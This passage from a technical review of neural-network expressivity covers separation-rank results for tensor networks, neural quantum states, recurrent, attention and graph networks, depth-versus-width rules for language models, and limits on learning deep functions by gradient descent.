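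Levine and colleagues conclude that a network with K = 5 and L = 20 could support the entanglement of systems up to 100×100. This is an estimate of scale, because the constant in the bound is unknown. They also note that computing an amplitude takes time proportional to N, compared with N² for the Boltzmann machines then in use. But this assumes a fixed depth, and if L grows like √N, as the volume law requires, the time grows like N^1.5. Even if the circuit's maximum entropy follows a volume law, a circuit with about √N parameters can represent only a small part of the states that follow one.

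### Neural networks that contract tensor networks

These comparisons matter to physicists who use neural networks to represent quantum states. In a neural quantum state, which Carleo and Troyer introduced in 2017, the network takes a configuration of the particles, such as a list of up and down spins, and outputs the configuration's amplitude or the logarithm of that amplitude. To find a ground state, physicists adjust the network's weights to lower the energy, which they estimate from sampled configurations.

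The results on ConvACs left open whether ordinary neural networks can do everything that tensor networks can. Sharir, Shashua and Carleo (2021), in *Neural tensor contractions and the expressive power of deep neural quantum states*, answered this by building networks that carry out the contractions themselves. Like implementations of ConvACs, these networks work with logarithms. For sums they use softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU:

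$$\ln(a+b)=\ln a+\operatorname{softplus}(\ln b-\ln a).$$

For a = 3 and b = 5, the right side is 1.099 + 0.981 = 2.079, which is ln 8. A softplus network can therefore exactly reproduce any circuit of sums and products whose numbers are all positive. Complex numbers require a fixed number of additional smooth operations, which the network approximates. A circuit with m edges and depth l becomes a network with on the order of m edges and depth l·log m, plus a term that depends mainly on the permitted error. The proof assumes that the real and imaginary parts of the output are never zero, though they may be extremely small.

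Errors must be measured on a log scale here because a typical amplitude of N spins has size about 2^(−N/2), so a network that always outputs zero has a tiny absolute error but is useless. If the logarithms of two states' amplitudes differ by at most ε for every configuration, the states' fidelity (their squared overlap, which is 1 for identical states) is at least 1 − ε².

For a matrix product state with N sites of dimension d and bond dimension χ, the construction gives a network of depth about log N with about N(d + χ)χ² edges. Conversely, some volume-law states can be represented by small neural networks but need exponentially many parameters as matrix product states or as PEPS, the standard two-dimensional tensor network. Sharir and colleagues obtained these states from overlapping ConvACs. For a grid of q×q spins, the corresponding softplus network has q/2 blocks of small convolutions.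 The 2024 review *Neural-network quantum states for many-body physics* likewise describes matrix product states of polynomial bond dimension as a strict subset of deep neural quantum states. The construction does not cover tensor networks such as MERA, whose individual amplitudes are hard to compute.

The theorem also implies that, wherever its assumptions hold, ConvACs cannot have a large advantage in expressive power over softplus networks, because a softplus network of similar size can compute the logarithm of a ConvAC's output.

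### Can networks learn volume-law ground states?

Even if a small network can represent a state, training may be unable to find it. Passetti, Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Can Neural Quantum States Learn Volume-Law Ground States?* (2023), using the Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev (SYK) model. The model describes fermions (the class of particles that includes electrons) on L sites, with random interactions among all groups of four sites. The entanglement entropy of its ground state follows a volume law but is lower than that of a random state.

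They studied systems of up to L = 18 sites, half of them occupied. At 18 sites the state has 48,620 amplitudes, few enough to compute exactly, so they trained fully connected networks directly to match the exact state. They then looked for the smallest network whose energy was within a relative error of 10⁻³ of the true value. In networks with two layers, the required number of units per site grew roughly as e^(0.33L). In deeper networks with four units per site in each layer, the required number of layers grew roughly as e^(0.41L). The networks reached this accuracy only when they had more parameters than the state had amplitudes, so they did not compress the state. Exact methods have handled the SYK model with up to 30 sites.

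Passetti and colleagues repeated the analysis for a second set of random interactions and got the same result. Changing the activation function, adding skip connections between layers and training on the energy did not help either. For the Heisenberg chain, a magnet in which only neighbouring spins interact, two layers with one unit per site were enough at every size, so the number of parameters grew only as L². But the Heisenberg chain has no random couplings, no fermions and much less entanglement than SYK, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible. Passetti and colleagues concluded that entanglement entropy does not determine whether a network can represent a state efficiently, because small networks were already known to represent some volume-law states. They suggested that networks designed for fermions might do better.

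Denis, Sinibaldi and Carleo followed up on the role of fermions in *Comment on "Can Neural Quantum States Learn Volume-Law Ground States?"* (2023; published in February 2025 in *Physical Review Letters*, like the original paper). They first trained two-layer networks on the quantum Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which all pairs of spins interact with random strengths and the ground state also follows a volume law. Over ten random instances, a number of parameters proportional to L² was enough to bring the average infidelity (one minus the fidelity) below 10⁻³, which is a stricter test than the same error in energy.

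They then turned to a fermion model with random hopping and random pairwise interactions between sites. A two-layer network like that of Passetti and colleagues failed to reach an infidelity of 10⁻³, and its errors grew with system size much as in the SYK study. A network that fed its outputs into a Slater determinant succeeded. Exchanging two fermions reverses the sign of their joint state, just as exchanging two rows of a determinant reverses its sign. This property is therefore built into the determinant, while an ordinary network has to learn the resulting pattern of signs from the amplitudes.

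In the most informative test, which removed the interactions altogether, the ordinary network still failed, even though the ground state of non-interacting fermions is a single determinant and easy to compute. Entanglement is therefore not needed to explain why such networks have trouble with fermions. The SYK case remains open, because Denis and colleagues did not train on the SYK model itself, whose interactions involve four sites at a time, and their determinant network might need exponentially many parameters there too. Both groups also trained on ground states they had computed exactly, which limits the system sizes and does not test whether a network can find an unknown state.

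### Entanglement and the number of nonlinear units

Neither side had a general upper limit on the entanglement of a neural quantum state, like the one that bond dimension sets for a matrix product state. *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states* (Paul, 2025) proves one for feed-forward networks. If the network applies k scalar nonlinear operations to n spins, the entanglement entropy of any group of spins is at most proportional to k log n.

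The proof starts from the fact that such a network depends on the spins only through at most k + 1 weighted sums. Each sum t splits into a part x from the spins in the group and a part y from the rest. If the amplitude were a polynomial in t, every power (x + y)^j would expand into j + 1 products of a function of x and a function of y. A polynomial of degree d in each of the k + 1 sums therefore has a Schmidt rank of at most

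$$\Big(\tfrac{(d+1)(d+2)}{2}\Big)^{k+1},$$

and the logarithm of this rank is proportional to k log d. A degree proportional to n makes the approximation error exponentially small, which gives the bound. This step requires smooth activation functions and weights that do not grow with n. The theorem does not cover ReLU, although Paul's simulations suggest that it behaves similarly.

A volume law thus requires at least on the order of n/log n nonlinear operations. The network that learned the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick ground state satisfies this bound, with about n operations. The overlapping circuits with √N parameters also satisfy it, because they apply the same few weights at all N positions and so perform far more nonlinear operations than they have parameters.

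A single nonlinear function of the sum of the spins can produce entropy that grows with n. For example, it can compute the Dicke state, which gives equal amplitudes to all configurations with as many spins up as down, and zero to the rest. A large block of this state has entropy of about ½ log n, and a matrix product state needs a bond dimension that grows polynomially with n to match this. In simulations with 22 spins and random weights, Paul found that the entropy of networks of cosine units stayed below a volume law until k was comparable to n.

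The bound limits only how much entanglement a network can produce, and low entanglement does not guarantee that a small network exists. The bound also does not apply directly to autoregressive networks, which generate a configuration one particle at a time, unless one counts the nonlinear operations in every step. For these networks, *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws of Neural Quantum States* (2026) derives a scaling law for exact representation from a different quantity, the mutual information between the two halves of the system. The predicted scaling agrees with analytical results for stabilizer states, which have a simple algebraic description, and with simulations of several other kinds of state.

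## The rank method applied to recurrent, attention and graph networks

The rank method works for any network whose output is a polynomial in values that are each computed from a single input. Researchers have used it to study multiplicative versions of other architectures. They found an exponential gap between recurrent networks and shallow circuits as well, and a limit on the benefit of depth in self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models.

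### Recurrent networks as tensor trains

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and passes a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets (2017), in *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks*, studied a version that multiplies the hidden state by values computed from the input. If the state after step t is a row vector **h**_t with r entries, then

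$$\mathbf{h}_t=\mathbf{h}_{t-1}\Big(\sum_{d=1}^{M}f_d(\mathbf{x}_t)\,G^{t}_{d}\Big),$$

where each G is an r×r matrix of weights. The matrices of the first step have a single row and those of the last step a single column, so the output is one number. Multiplying out the brackets gives the coefficient tensor as a product of matrices:

$$\mathcal{A}_{d_1\ldots d_N}=G^{1}_{d_1}G^{2}_{d_2}\cdots G^{N}_{d_N}.$$

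This is a tensor train, and the width of the hidden state is its bond dimension.

The matching function for four patches has this form. After the first patch, the state is (f₁(x₁), f₂(x₁)). The second step reduces it to the number f₁(x₁)f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₁)f₂(x₂), the third multiplies that number by (f₁(x₃), f₂(x₃)), and the fourth completes the product. Khrulkov and colleagues used a larger version of this function to prove that a shallow circuit needs at least min(M, r)^(N/2) channels to match almost any recurrent network of this kind, the same bound as for a deep ConvAC.

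Chains and trees can reproduce each other with much smaller widths. A tree needs a width of at most r² to reproduce a chain of width r, because separating a block of neighbouring inputs from the rest cuts at most two bonds of the chain, one at each end. A chain needs a width of at most r^(log₂N/2) to reproduce a tree of width r with N inputs, which is r³ for 64 inputs. For example, separating the first 21 of 64 inputs from the rest takes three cuts in the tree, above blocks of 16, 4 and 1 inputs. Neither bound can be improved in general.

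The order of the inputs can matter far more than the choice between a chain and a tree. Suppose the network has to compare each input in the first half of a sequence of length N with its counterpart in the second half. Width M is enough if the network reads each pair together, but if it reads the whole first half first, its state at the midpoint must hold M^(N/2) numbers.

The theorem allows different weights at every step, whereas real recurrent networks share weights across steps. Khrulkov and colleagues hypothesized that the result also holds for shared weights. They checked this on random tensors with six inputs, 1,000 for each combination of sizes, and found no exception. A simple construction proves a slightly weaker bound. The state has one neutral entry and M entries that each store one type of input. At every step, the same weights move the state from neutral to the entry for the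 current input, or back to neutral if the current input matches the stored one. This computes the matching function with width M + 1, so the exponential bound holds for shared weights with min(M, r − 1) in place of min(M, r).

In practice the gap was much smaller. Khrulkov and colleagues trained tensor-train networks and shallow networks on CIFAR-10 and compared how well they fitted the training images. The tensor-train networks fitted them better, but the shallow ones needed only polynomially more width to match them. The best test accuracies were 45 and 20 percent respectively. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that the functions that fit natural images may belong to the exceptional set of measure zero, or that training may fail to find good weights. Training was certainly part of the problem, because some wider shallow networks fitted the data worse than narrower ones, even though a wider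 network can represent everything a narrower one can. The experiment therefore does not measure expressive power alone.

*Generalized Tensor Models for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) extends the connection to hidden states with other nonlinearities and analyses the ReLU case in detail, much as Cohen and Shashua did for convolutional networks.

### Memory from the start of a sequence to its end

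A gap to shallow convolutional circuits does not explain why practitioners stack several recurrent layers. Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, addressed this with recurrent arithmetic circuits, which use the same weights at every step and update the state by

$$\mathbf{h}_t=\big(W^{H}\mathbf{h}_{t-1}\big)\ast\big(W^{I}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_t)\big),$$

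where ∗ multiplies entry by entry and **f**(x_t) holds the M representation values. An ordinary recurrent network adds the two vectors and applies an activation function. In a deep version, each layer takes the state of the layer below as its input at every step.

The start–end separation rank is the separation rank between the first and second halves of the sequence. With one layer and r channels, it equals min(r, M^(N/2)) for almost all weights. The second half of the computation depends on the first only through the r entries of the state at the midpoint, and the output is linear in those entries, so a sum of r products is enough for a sequence of any length.

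With two layers, the rank for almost all weights is at least

$$\binom{q+N/2-1}{N/2},\qquad q=\min(M,r).$$

This coefficient counts the ways to choose N/2 items from q kinds with repetition allowed. It arises because the second layer multiplies its own state by the first layer's state at every step. It does this N/2 times during the second half of the sequence, and each factor from the first layer can depend on both halves. Levine and colleagues chose weights for which the matricized grid tensor is essentially a matrix of rank q with every entry raised to the power N/2. For q = 2, an entry such as (ab + cd)^(N/2) expands into N/2 + 1 different products, and in general there is one product for each choice the coefficient counts.

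With ten channels, M = 10 and 64 inputs, the bound is about 350 million, so a one-layer circuit would need that many channels. Doubling the sequence to 128 inputs raises the bound to 97 billion. For a fixed width, the bound grows only as a polynomial of degree q − 1 in the sequence length. With M = 2 and 64 inputs, the bound is 33, which a one-layer circuit with 33 channels reaches.

Levine and colleagues conjecture that further layers raise the rank much more. In their construction, a third layer increases the number of repeated factors for 64 inputs from 32 to 528. They prove that the factors repeat this often, but not that the matrix reaches the corresponding rank.

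They tested ordinary recurrent networks with one to three layers on two synthetic tasks, comparing networks that used the same number of multiplications. In the first, the network had to reproduce 30 characters from a 32-letter alphabet after a long delay. In the second, it had to decide whether the two halves of a sequence matched in every position, in half of them or in none. Deeper networks handled longer delays and longer sequences. On the second task, a three-layer network succeeded with 120 characters, compared with 40 for a one-layer network.

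These results support stacking layers, but neither task requires a very high start–end rank. In the copying task, each output depends on a single earlier character, so the score for a given letter is separable. In the matching task, the class scores can be linear functions of the number of matching positions, which have rank at most about nN/2 for an alphabet of n letters. The copying task tests how much a network can store rather than its ability to relate stored inputs to new ones.

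*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two abilities by studying recurrent networks without multiplication or activation functions. At any depth, such a network computes a linear function of its inputs. Its output is therefore a function of the first half of the inputs plus a function of the second half, so its start–end separation rank never exceeds 2. Every additional layer still enlarges the set of functions the network can compute.

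The proof uses a delay task, in which the network must output the input from p steps earlier. With L layers of n units, this is possible only up to p = L(n − 1), because information moves through the units step by step. Four layers of ten units can delay an input by 36 steps with 750 weights and biases. A single layer needs 37 units and 1,443 weights and biases for the same delay. Depth saves parameters here because the parameter count grows with the square of the width but only linearly with depth. Lizaire and colleagues proved that, for the same total number of units, a single layer is more expressive because it can connect any unit to any other.

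They then reintroduced multiplication. In multiplicative networks, depth also increases the maximum degree of the polynomials that the network can compute, exponentially in the number of layers. But a single multiplicative layer can compute some functions that require tracking a changing state and that no number of layers can compute if their activation functions act only between layers, not between time steps. On real data, including Shakespeare's text, depth improved performance fairly consistently, but its advantage per parameter varied by task.

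### Self-attention and the limit set by width

Most language models use transformers, whose layers combine self-attention with a small feed-forward network. Self-attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position in a text. The inner products of a position's query with all the keys measure how relevant each position is to it. The softmax function turns these inner products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own parameters. The feed-forward network, which contains the ReLU activations, then processes each position separately.

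Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, analysed a version without softmax, ReLU or layer normalization (a rescaling step that mainly helps training). With H heads, each layer computes

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\langle Q_h\mathbf{x}_i,\,K_h\mathbf{x}_j\big\rangle\,O_hV_h\mathbf{x}_j,$$

where Q, K, V and O are weight matrices. Every term contains three input vectors, so one layer computes polynomials of degree 3, and L layers compute polynomials of degree 3^L.

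Levine and colleagues defend these simplifications by pointing out that only attention mixes information from different positions. They cite an experiment in which a transformer performed all its attention steps first and all its feed-forward steps afterwards. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 18.82, compared with 18.63 for the usual arrangement. The experiment supports the focus on attention, but the model still contained softmax and ReLU, so the result does not establish that depth has the same effect without them.

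Attention has no fixed windows, and the separation rank in this model is the same for every partition of the inputs into two equal groups. Its maximum depends only on the depth L and the width m, which is the number of values per position. Levine and colleagues found two regimes, separated at L = log₃ m.

- Below the threshold, for almost all weights, the logarithm (base 3) of the rank lies between 3^(L−2)(log₃(m − H) + 2 − L − log₃2) and ½(3^L − 1) log₃(m + H). The rank grows double-exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.
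- Above the threshold, the logarithm of the rank lies between roughly ½mL and 2mL, apart from lower-order terms. Depth and width now contribute equally.

A rough count of the different products of D factors chosen from m variables explains the change. This count is the same kind of coefficient as in the recurrent bound. It grows roughly like m^D when D is much smaller than m, and like D^m when D is much larger. For a polynomial of degree D ≈ 3^L, m^D is double-exponential in L, while D^m is exponential in mL. The two regimes meet where 3^L is about m. Beyond that point, a deeper network still produces products of higher degree, but the m variables at each position limit how many are independent.

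Below the threshold, a shallower network can match a deeper one only if its width grows double-exponentially with the ratio of their depths. Above the threshold, a shallower network of polynomial width can have a higher separation rank than the deeper one. The theorem therefore shows that depth loses its advantage in separation rank. It does not show the same for expressive power in general, because whether the shallower network can also compute the deeper one's function is an open conjecture.

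### The fitted rule for depth and width

Taken literally, the threshold is very low, at about 6 layers for a width of 768 and between 8 and 9 for a width of 12,288. The larger width is that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 96 layers. Levine and colleagues therefore ran experiments to locate the transition in real transformers, with softmax, ReLU and normalization restored. They trained language models with 6 to 48 layers and between a million and 600 million parameters on Wikipedia, books and web pages.

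For each pair of neighbouring depths, such as 6 and 12 layers, they compared models with the same number of parameters. In small models the additional layers did not help, and in larger ones the deeper network was better. The width at the transition followed the line

$$\ln m=5.039+0.0555\,L$$

closely (R² = 0.998). Since a transformer has about 12Lm² parameters, this line determines a depth and a width for every model size.

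The fitted rule is exponential, as in the theory, but the theoretical threshold, ln m = 1.10L, has a slope 20 times as steep. It would put the transition at a width of 729 for 6 layers and 1.5 · 10¹⁷ for 36 layers, whereas the fitted widths are about 215 and 1,140. In the experiments, deeper networks were also sometimes worse than shallower ones at small sizes, which the theory does not predict. Levine and colleagues concluded that a network can be too deep as well as too shallow, and took the fitted line as the optimal depth for each size.

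They then extrapolated from six transition points to models more than a thousand times larger. According to the rule, most versions of GPT-3 had too few layers, but the largest had too many. A trillion-parameter model should have 95 layers and a width of 30,100, so most further growth should come from added width.

### The rule and later language models

The table compares the rule with models built at the time and since. The recommended depths for GPT-3 come from Levine and colleagues, and the others follow from their formula. The layer counts for Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, are those given by Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*

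| Model | Parameters | Layers | Layers according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 40 | 60 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 28 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 48 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 billion | 64 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 87 |

Developers have not followed the rule. Their small models are shallower than it recommends, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384, is deeper and narrower. But developers also choose shapes for speed and convenience, so their choices are weak evidence about which shape is best.

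Controlled comparisons are more informative, but their results conflict. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the best depth grows as computation to the power 0.12 and the best width as computation to the power 0.34. A model with a thousand times as many parameters should therefore be 2.8 times deeper. The rule of Levine and colleagues gives a similar factor of 2.4 between one billion and one trillion parameters, but it recommends different depths. In Fahim and Karim's experiments, a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion parameters clearly beat a 64-layer model with 6.4 billion, although 64 is much closer to the Levine rule's optimum of about 54.

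*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead models the loss as the sum of a term inversely proportional to width and one inversely proportional to depth. Minimizing this sum for a fixed number of parameters gives a constant ratio of width to depth, so a model a thousand times larger should have ten times as many layers. The predicted ratio is close to those of several model families, including GPT-3. Width and depth are commonly scaled in proportion, but *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory could not justify this as the best use of computation.

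Part of the disagreement may come from how the models are built and trained. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work by Dey and colleagues showing that adjusting initialization and optimization to a model's depth can make deep models more efficient. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares different ways of connecting layers in models with 1.6 billion parameters. At this size, adding layers stopped helping with one existing alternative to the standard design but kept reducing the error with the newly proposed one. An optimal depth measured for one design therefore need not hold for another, and separation rank cannot predict such differences because it depends only on what a network can represent.

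### How trained language models use their layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in existing language models and measured how much the later layers' contributions to this vector changed. Their paper, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly examined Llama 3.1 70B, along with models from the Qwen family.

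Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly affected the later layers. Skipping one in the second half still changed the prediction of the next word, but had little effect on other layers and almost none on the processing of later words. The second half seems to mostly refine the current prediction. Harder mathematics problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not shift the computation to later layers. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps that predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread similar computations over more layers.

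They suggest that the width of the residual stream may be a bottleneck, because layers that work independently need all their information at the same time. This resembles Levine and colleagues' explanation for the limits of depth, but the measurements concern what trained models do, not what they could represent. Among 132 openly available models, deeper ones still scored higher on benchmarks, even after adjusting for other measures of size.

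Hu and colleagues applied similar measurements to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Judged by where layers switch from erasing features to strengthening them, the models used a fairly stable share of their layers. Neither training for long chains of reasoning nor harder tasks increased this share consistently. The data are also evidence against a simple width-based cap on the number of layers used. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models both have a width of 5,120, yet on one task the switch occurred at layer 27 of 48 in the smaller model and layer 43 of 64 in the larger one.

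These numbers depend heavily on the measure. In the same 32-billion-parameter model, the most likely next words began to resemble the final prediction only at layer 61. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

The shallow use of depth may also come from training. When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was stronger when the models were not also trained to predict the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly did not produce it.

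Separation rank also does not measure how many steps a computation must perform in sequence, so it misses one of the clearest benefits of depth in transformers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill, 2025) proves that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve sequential problems, such as recognizing regular languages, that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve under standard assumptions in complexity theory. For these problems, adding layers is more efficient than adding width. In experiments, the depth needed for successful training closely matched the theoretical requirement.

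### Walks in graph networks

In a graph neural network, each vertex repeatedly combines its own vector with those of its neighbours. *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices* (Razin, Verbin and Cohen, 2022) analyses networks that combine vectors by multiplication, and bounds their separation rank by counting walks through the graph. For a network with L layers that produces one output for the whole graph, the logarithm of the rank is at most log(width) · (4W + 1), where W is the number of walks of length L − 1 that start at a vertex with an edge across the partition. Nearly matching lower bounds hold for almost all weights. To test this with ordinary graph networks, Razin and colleagues used two fully connected groups of 16 vertices, joined by a single edge. Each vertex held a patch from one of two images, and the network had to decide whether the images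 showed the same kind of clothing. With three layers and a partition that separates the two images, W is 548 if each group holds one image and 8,258 if each group holds half of both. Mixing the images raised test accuracy from 53.7 to 64.8 percent in one type of network and from 52.7 to 66.2 percent in another, and training accuracy also rose. Razin and colleagues also used the result to choose which edges to delete from large graphs, and their method preserved accuracy better than the alternatives they tested.

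## Whether gradient descent can find functions that need depth

The rank theorems establish which functions a network of a given size can represent. They leave open whether training can find the right weights and how many examples it needs. Zhao likewise treats representation, optimization and generalization as separate problems that rest on separate assumptions. For neural quantum states, it was already in doubt whether training can find the right weights.

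Parity functions are an example of functions that a network can represent but gradient descent fails to find. Each input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at certain hidden positions. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of polynomial width can represent any such function. Slightly more than n random examples are enough to identify the hidden positions, because each example gives one linear equation modulo 2. Gradient descent still fails for large n, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with one wrong position therefore scores no better than a guess with every position wrong, and the gradient contains almost no information about the hidden positions. If most functions that need depth are also this hard for gradient descent to find, depth efficiency explains little about trained networks.

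### Fractals with coarse and fine detail

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this problem with fractals, shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves. Its simplest example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n levels. Points in the 2ⁿ remaining intervals are positive examples, points in the gaps are negative ones, and each class makes up half of the data.

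A ReLU network of width 10 and depth 2n + 1 can classify every point correctly except in a thin margin at the edges of the intervals, where there are no examples. Each block of layers folds the two halves of the set on top of each other, so the next block processes both at once. A network with one hidden layer of k units has at most k + 1 linear pieces and needs a separate piece for each positive interval, so with 20 levels it needs about a million units.

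A shallower network's accuracy depends on where the negative examples lie. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an approximation curve, P(j), which is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the first j levels and labels every point outside their gaps as positive. The curve starts at P(0) = ½ and ends at P(n) = 1. With five levels and negative examples spread evenly over them, it rises in steps of 0.1, so a network that resolves only two levels classifies 70 percent of examples correctly. If all the negative examples lie in the smallest gaps, the curve stays at 0.5 until the last level, and a network too shallow to resolve that level does little better than chance.

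The main theorem links this curve to training. Take a network of depth t and width k with random initial weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, no entry of its weight gradient exceeds

$$5\big(P(j)-\tfrac12\big)\qquad\text{for any level } j<n \text{ with } j>\frac{\log(4tk^2/\delta)}{\log(3/2)}.$$

When all the negative examples lie in the smallest gaps, the gradient is zero and the network's error is ½. The intervals left after j levels have a total length of only (2/3)ʲ, so the points where the initial network bends almost certainly miss all of them, and the network is linear on each interval. Within an interval, the positive and negative examples have the same average position, so no small change to a linear function can separate them.

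A corollary is that if shallow networks beat chance by only an exponentially small margin on a Cantor distribution, the gradient of a deep network is also exponentially small on that distribution. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that this holds for distributions in general, which would mean that a deep network can learn only functions that a shallow one can at least partly approximate.

The theorem concerns the start of training, and a small gradient there is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. With the initial weights and the bias of ½ that the theorem specifies, every ReLU unit is active for all inputs between 0 and 1, so the network starts out linear. Both classes have an average position of ½ in every Cantor distribution, so with this initialization the gradient starts at zero for hard distributions and also for easy ones, where most negative examples lie in large gaps.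 Malach and Shalev-Shwartz report a similar result for smaller biases, and they argue that the loss is so flat around the starting point that random steps are very unlikely to help.

For more direct evidence, they trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, deeper networks used their parameters more efficiently than shallower ones, and a wide enough network of depth 5 made almost no errors. As more of the negative examples moved to the finest levels, the accuracy of the best depth-5 networks fell sharply. Two other fractals gave the same result, but in the Sierpinski triangle, moving the negative examples made no difference to wide networks, possibly because the triangle has only 3⁵ = 243 pieces at five levels, compared with 1,024 in the two-dimensional Cantor set.

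### A condition for learning with deep networks

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of the conjecture for a much larger class of functions. They measure error by the hinge loss, max(1 − y·h(x), 0) for a label y of 1 or −1, which equals 1 if the network always outputs zero. Their result uses a very modest requirement called weak approximation. A class of networks weakly approximates a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … if it can bring the loss for each f_n to at most 1 − 1/p(n), for some polynomial p.

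Suppose that ReLU networks with three layers fail to meet it. More precisely, let α(n) grow faster than any polynomial, and suppose that no three-layer network of width 2d·α(n)^d brings the loss below 1 − 1/α(n), where d is the input dimension. If a deep network with p parameters then takes T steps of gradient descent with a step size of at most 1, its loss falls by at most

$$c\,\frac{T^2\sqrt p}{\alpha(n)},$$

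where c does not depend on n. With a million parameters, a million steps and α(n) = 2ⁿ, this is about 10⁻¹⁵·c for n = 100. The depth of the trained network doesn't matter, even if some setting of its weights represents f_n perfectly.

The proof shows that each entry of the gradient is small. Each entry is the average, over inputs, of the target function times the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. Near a standard initialization, this derivative is a smooth function of the input, so a three-layer network can approximate it. If the average were large, that three-layer network would correlate with the target and so weakly approximate it. No three-layer network does, so the average must be tiny.

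Telgarsky's sawtooth, converted into labels of 1 and −1, meets the conditions of the theorem. A deep network can represent it with few units, but gradient descent can't learn it.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniform on a cube of fixed dimension d, and only the complexity of the function grows with n. It also requires differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU in the trained network, though Malach and colleagues expect the result to extend to it. Finally, it covers only gradient descent that uses the exact gradient over the whole distribution. They cite a result by Abbe and Sandon that training on one example at a time can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so proving a similar limit for that kind of training would require unproven assumptions in complexity theory.

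A companion theorem allows the input dimension to vary and concerns statistical query algorithms, which receive approximate averages over the data but never individual examples. Such an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions slightly better than chance exactly when a single list of polynomially many features has weighted sums that weakly approximate every function in the class. Parity functions have no such list, so no efficient statistical query algorithm learns them.

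### Functions drawn from a random ConvAC

Neither paper discusses ConvACs, so applying their results to functions computed by random ConvACs is an inference. The theorem on gradient descent doesn't apply directly, because the number of patches N grows in the ConvAC results, and the input dimension grows with it. The width 2d·α(n)^d then becomes so large that three-layer networks of that width can approximate any reasonably smooth function.

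The two theories also differ in which shallow networks they compare with deep ones. The matching function for 64 patches needs 4.3 billion channels in a shallow ConvAC. If each patch is a single pixel with value 0 or 1, a three-layer ReLU network computes the same function with 65 hidden units. Two units for each of the 32 pairs compute the absolute difference between the pixels, and one more unit subtracts the sum of these differences from 1. So a function that needs depth in a ConvAC can still be easy for other kinds of shallow networks.

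The theorem on statistical queries is more useful here. Consider circuits with M = 2, two channels in the first hidden layer, one channel in every later layer, and independent Gaussian weights at every position. The score is then a product of N/2 factors, one for each pair of neighbouring patches. Let the label be the sign of the score, which is the product of the signs of the factors. If the patches are independent, the correlation between the labels of two random circuits is a product of N/2 numbers between −1 and 1, so it typically shrinks exponentially with N. The correlation between their scores shrinks in the same way. With orthonormal representation functions and 64 patches, its root-mean-square value is 2⁻³², about 2·10⁻¹⁰.

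Such a family contains exponentially many functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another, which is also why parity is hard to learn. So no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn these circuits even slightly better than chance. Gradient descent on a second random circuit would have the same problem, because the part of its gradient that depends on the target contains at least 31 of the 32 small factors. The argument doesn't directly cover circuits with several channels in the later layers, which sum many such products.

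Two other papers also suggest that functions computed by deep networks can be hard to learn. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) studies functions that repeatedly combine disjoint groups of independent inputs in nonlinear ways, as a network without overlapping windows does. Small random changes to the inputs often change the output of these functions, which implies lower bounds for statistical query algorithms. The bounds apply to agnostic learning, in which the labels need not come from any function in the class. This is harder than learning from a ConvAC's own labels. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) remark that learning from labels supplied by a deep convolutional network would take a number of examples exponential in the input dimension. They base this on earlier work on wide convolutional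 networks.

If this inference is right, training could never find most of the functions that are typical in the sense of the 2016 theorem. The theorem would still correctly describe which functions the deep circuit can express, but trained networks would compute only a small and unusual subset of them, especially since training tends to favour low-rank tensors.

### Training that succeeds only with more depth

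Malach and colleagues point out that their results don't cover several well-known separations between two and three layers, including Eldan and Shamir's, because two-layer networks seem to approximate those functions weakly. Their results therefore don't rule out functions that a shallow network can approximate roughly and only a deeper one can learn accurately.

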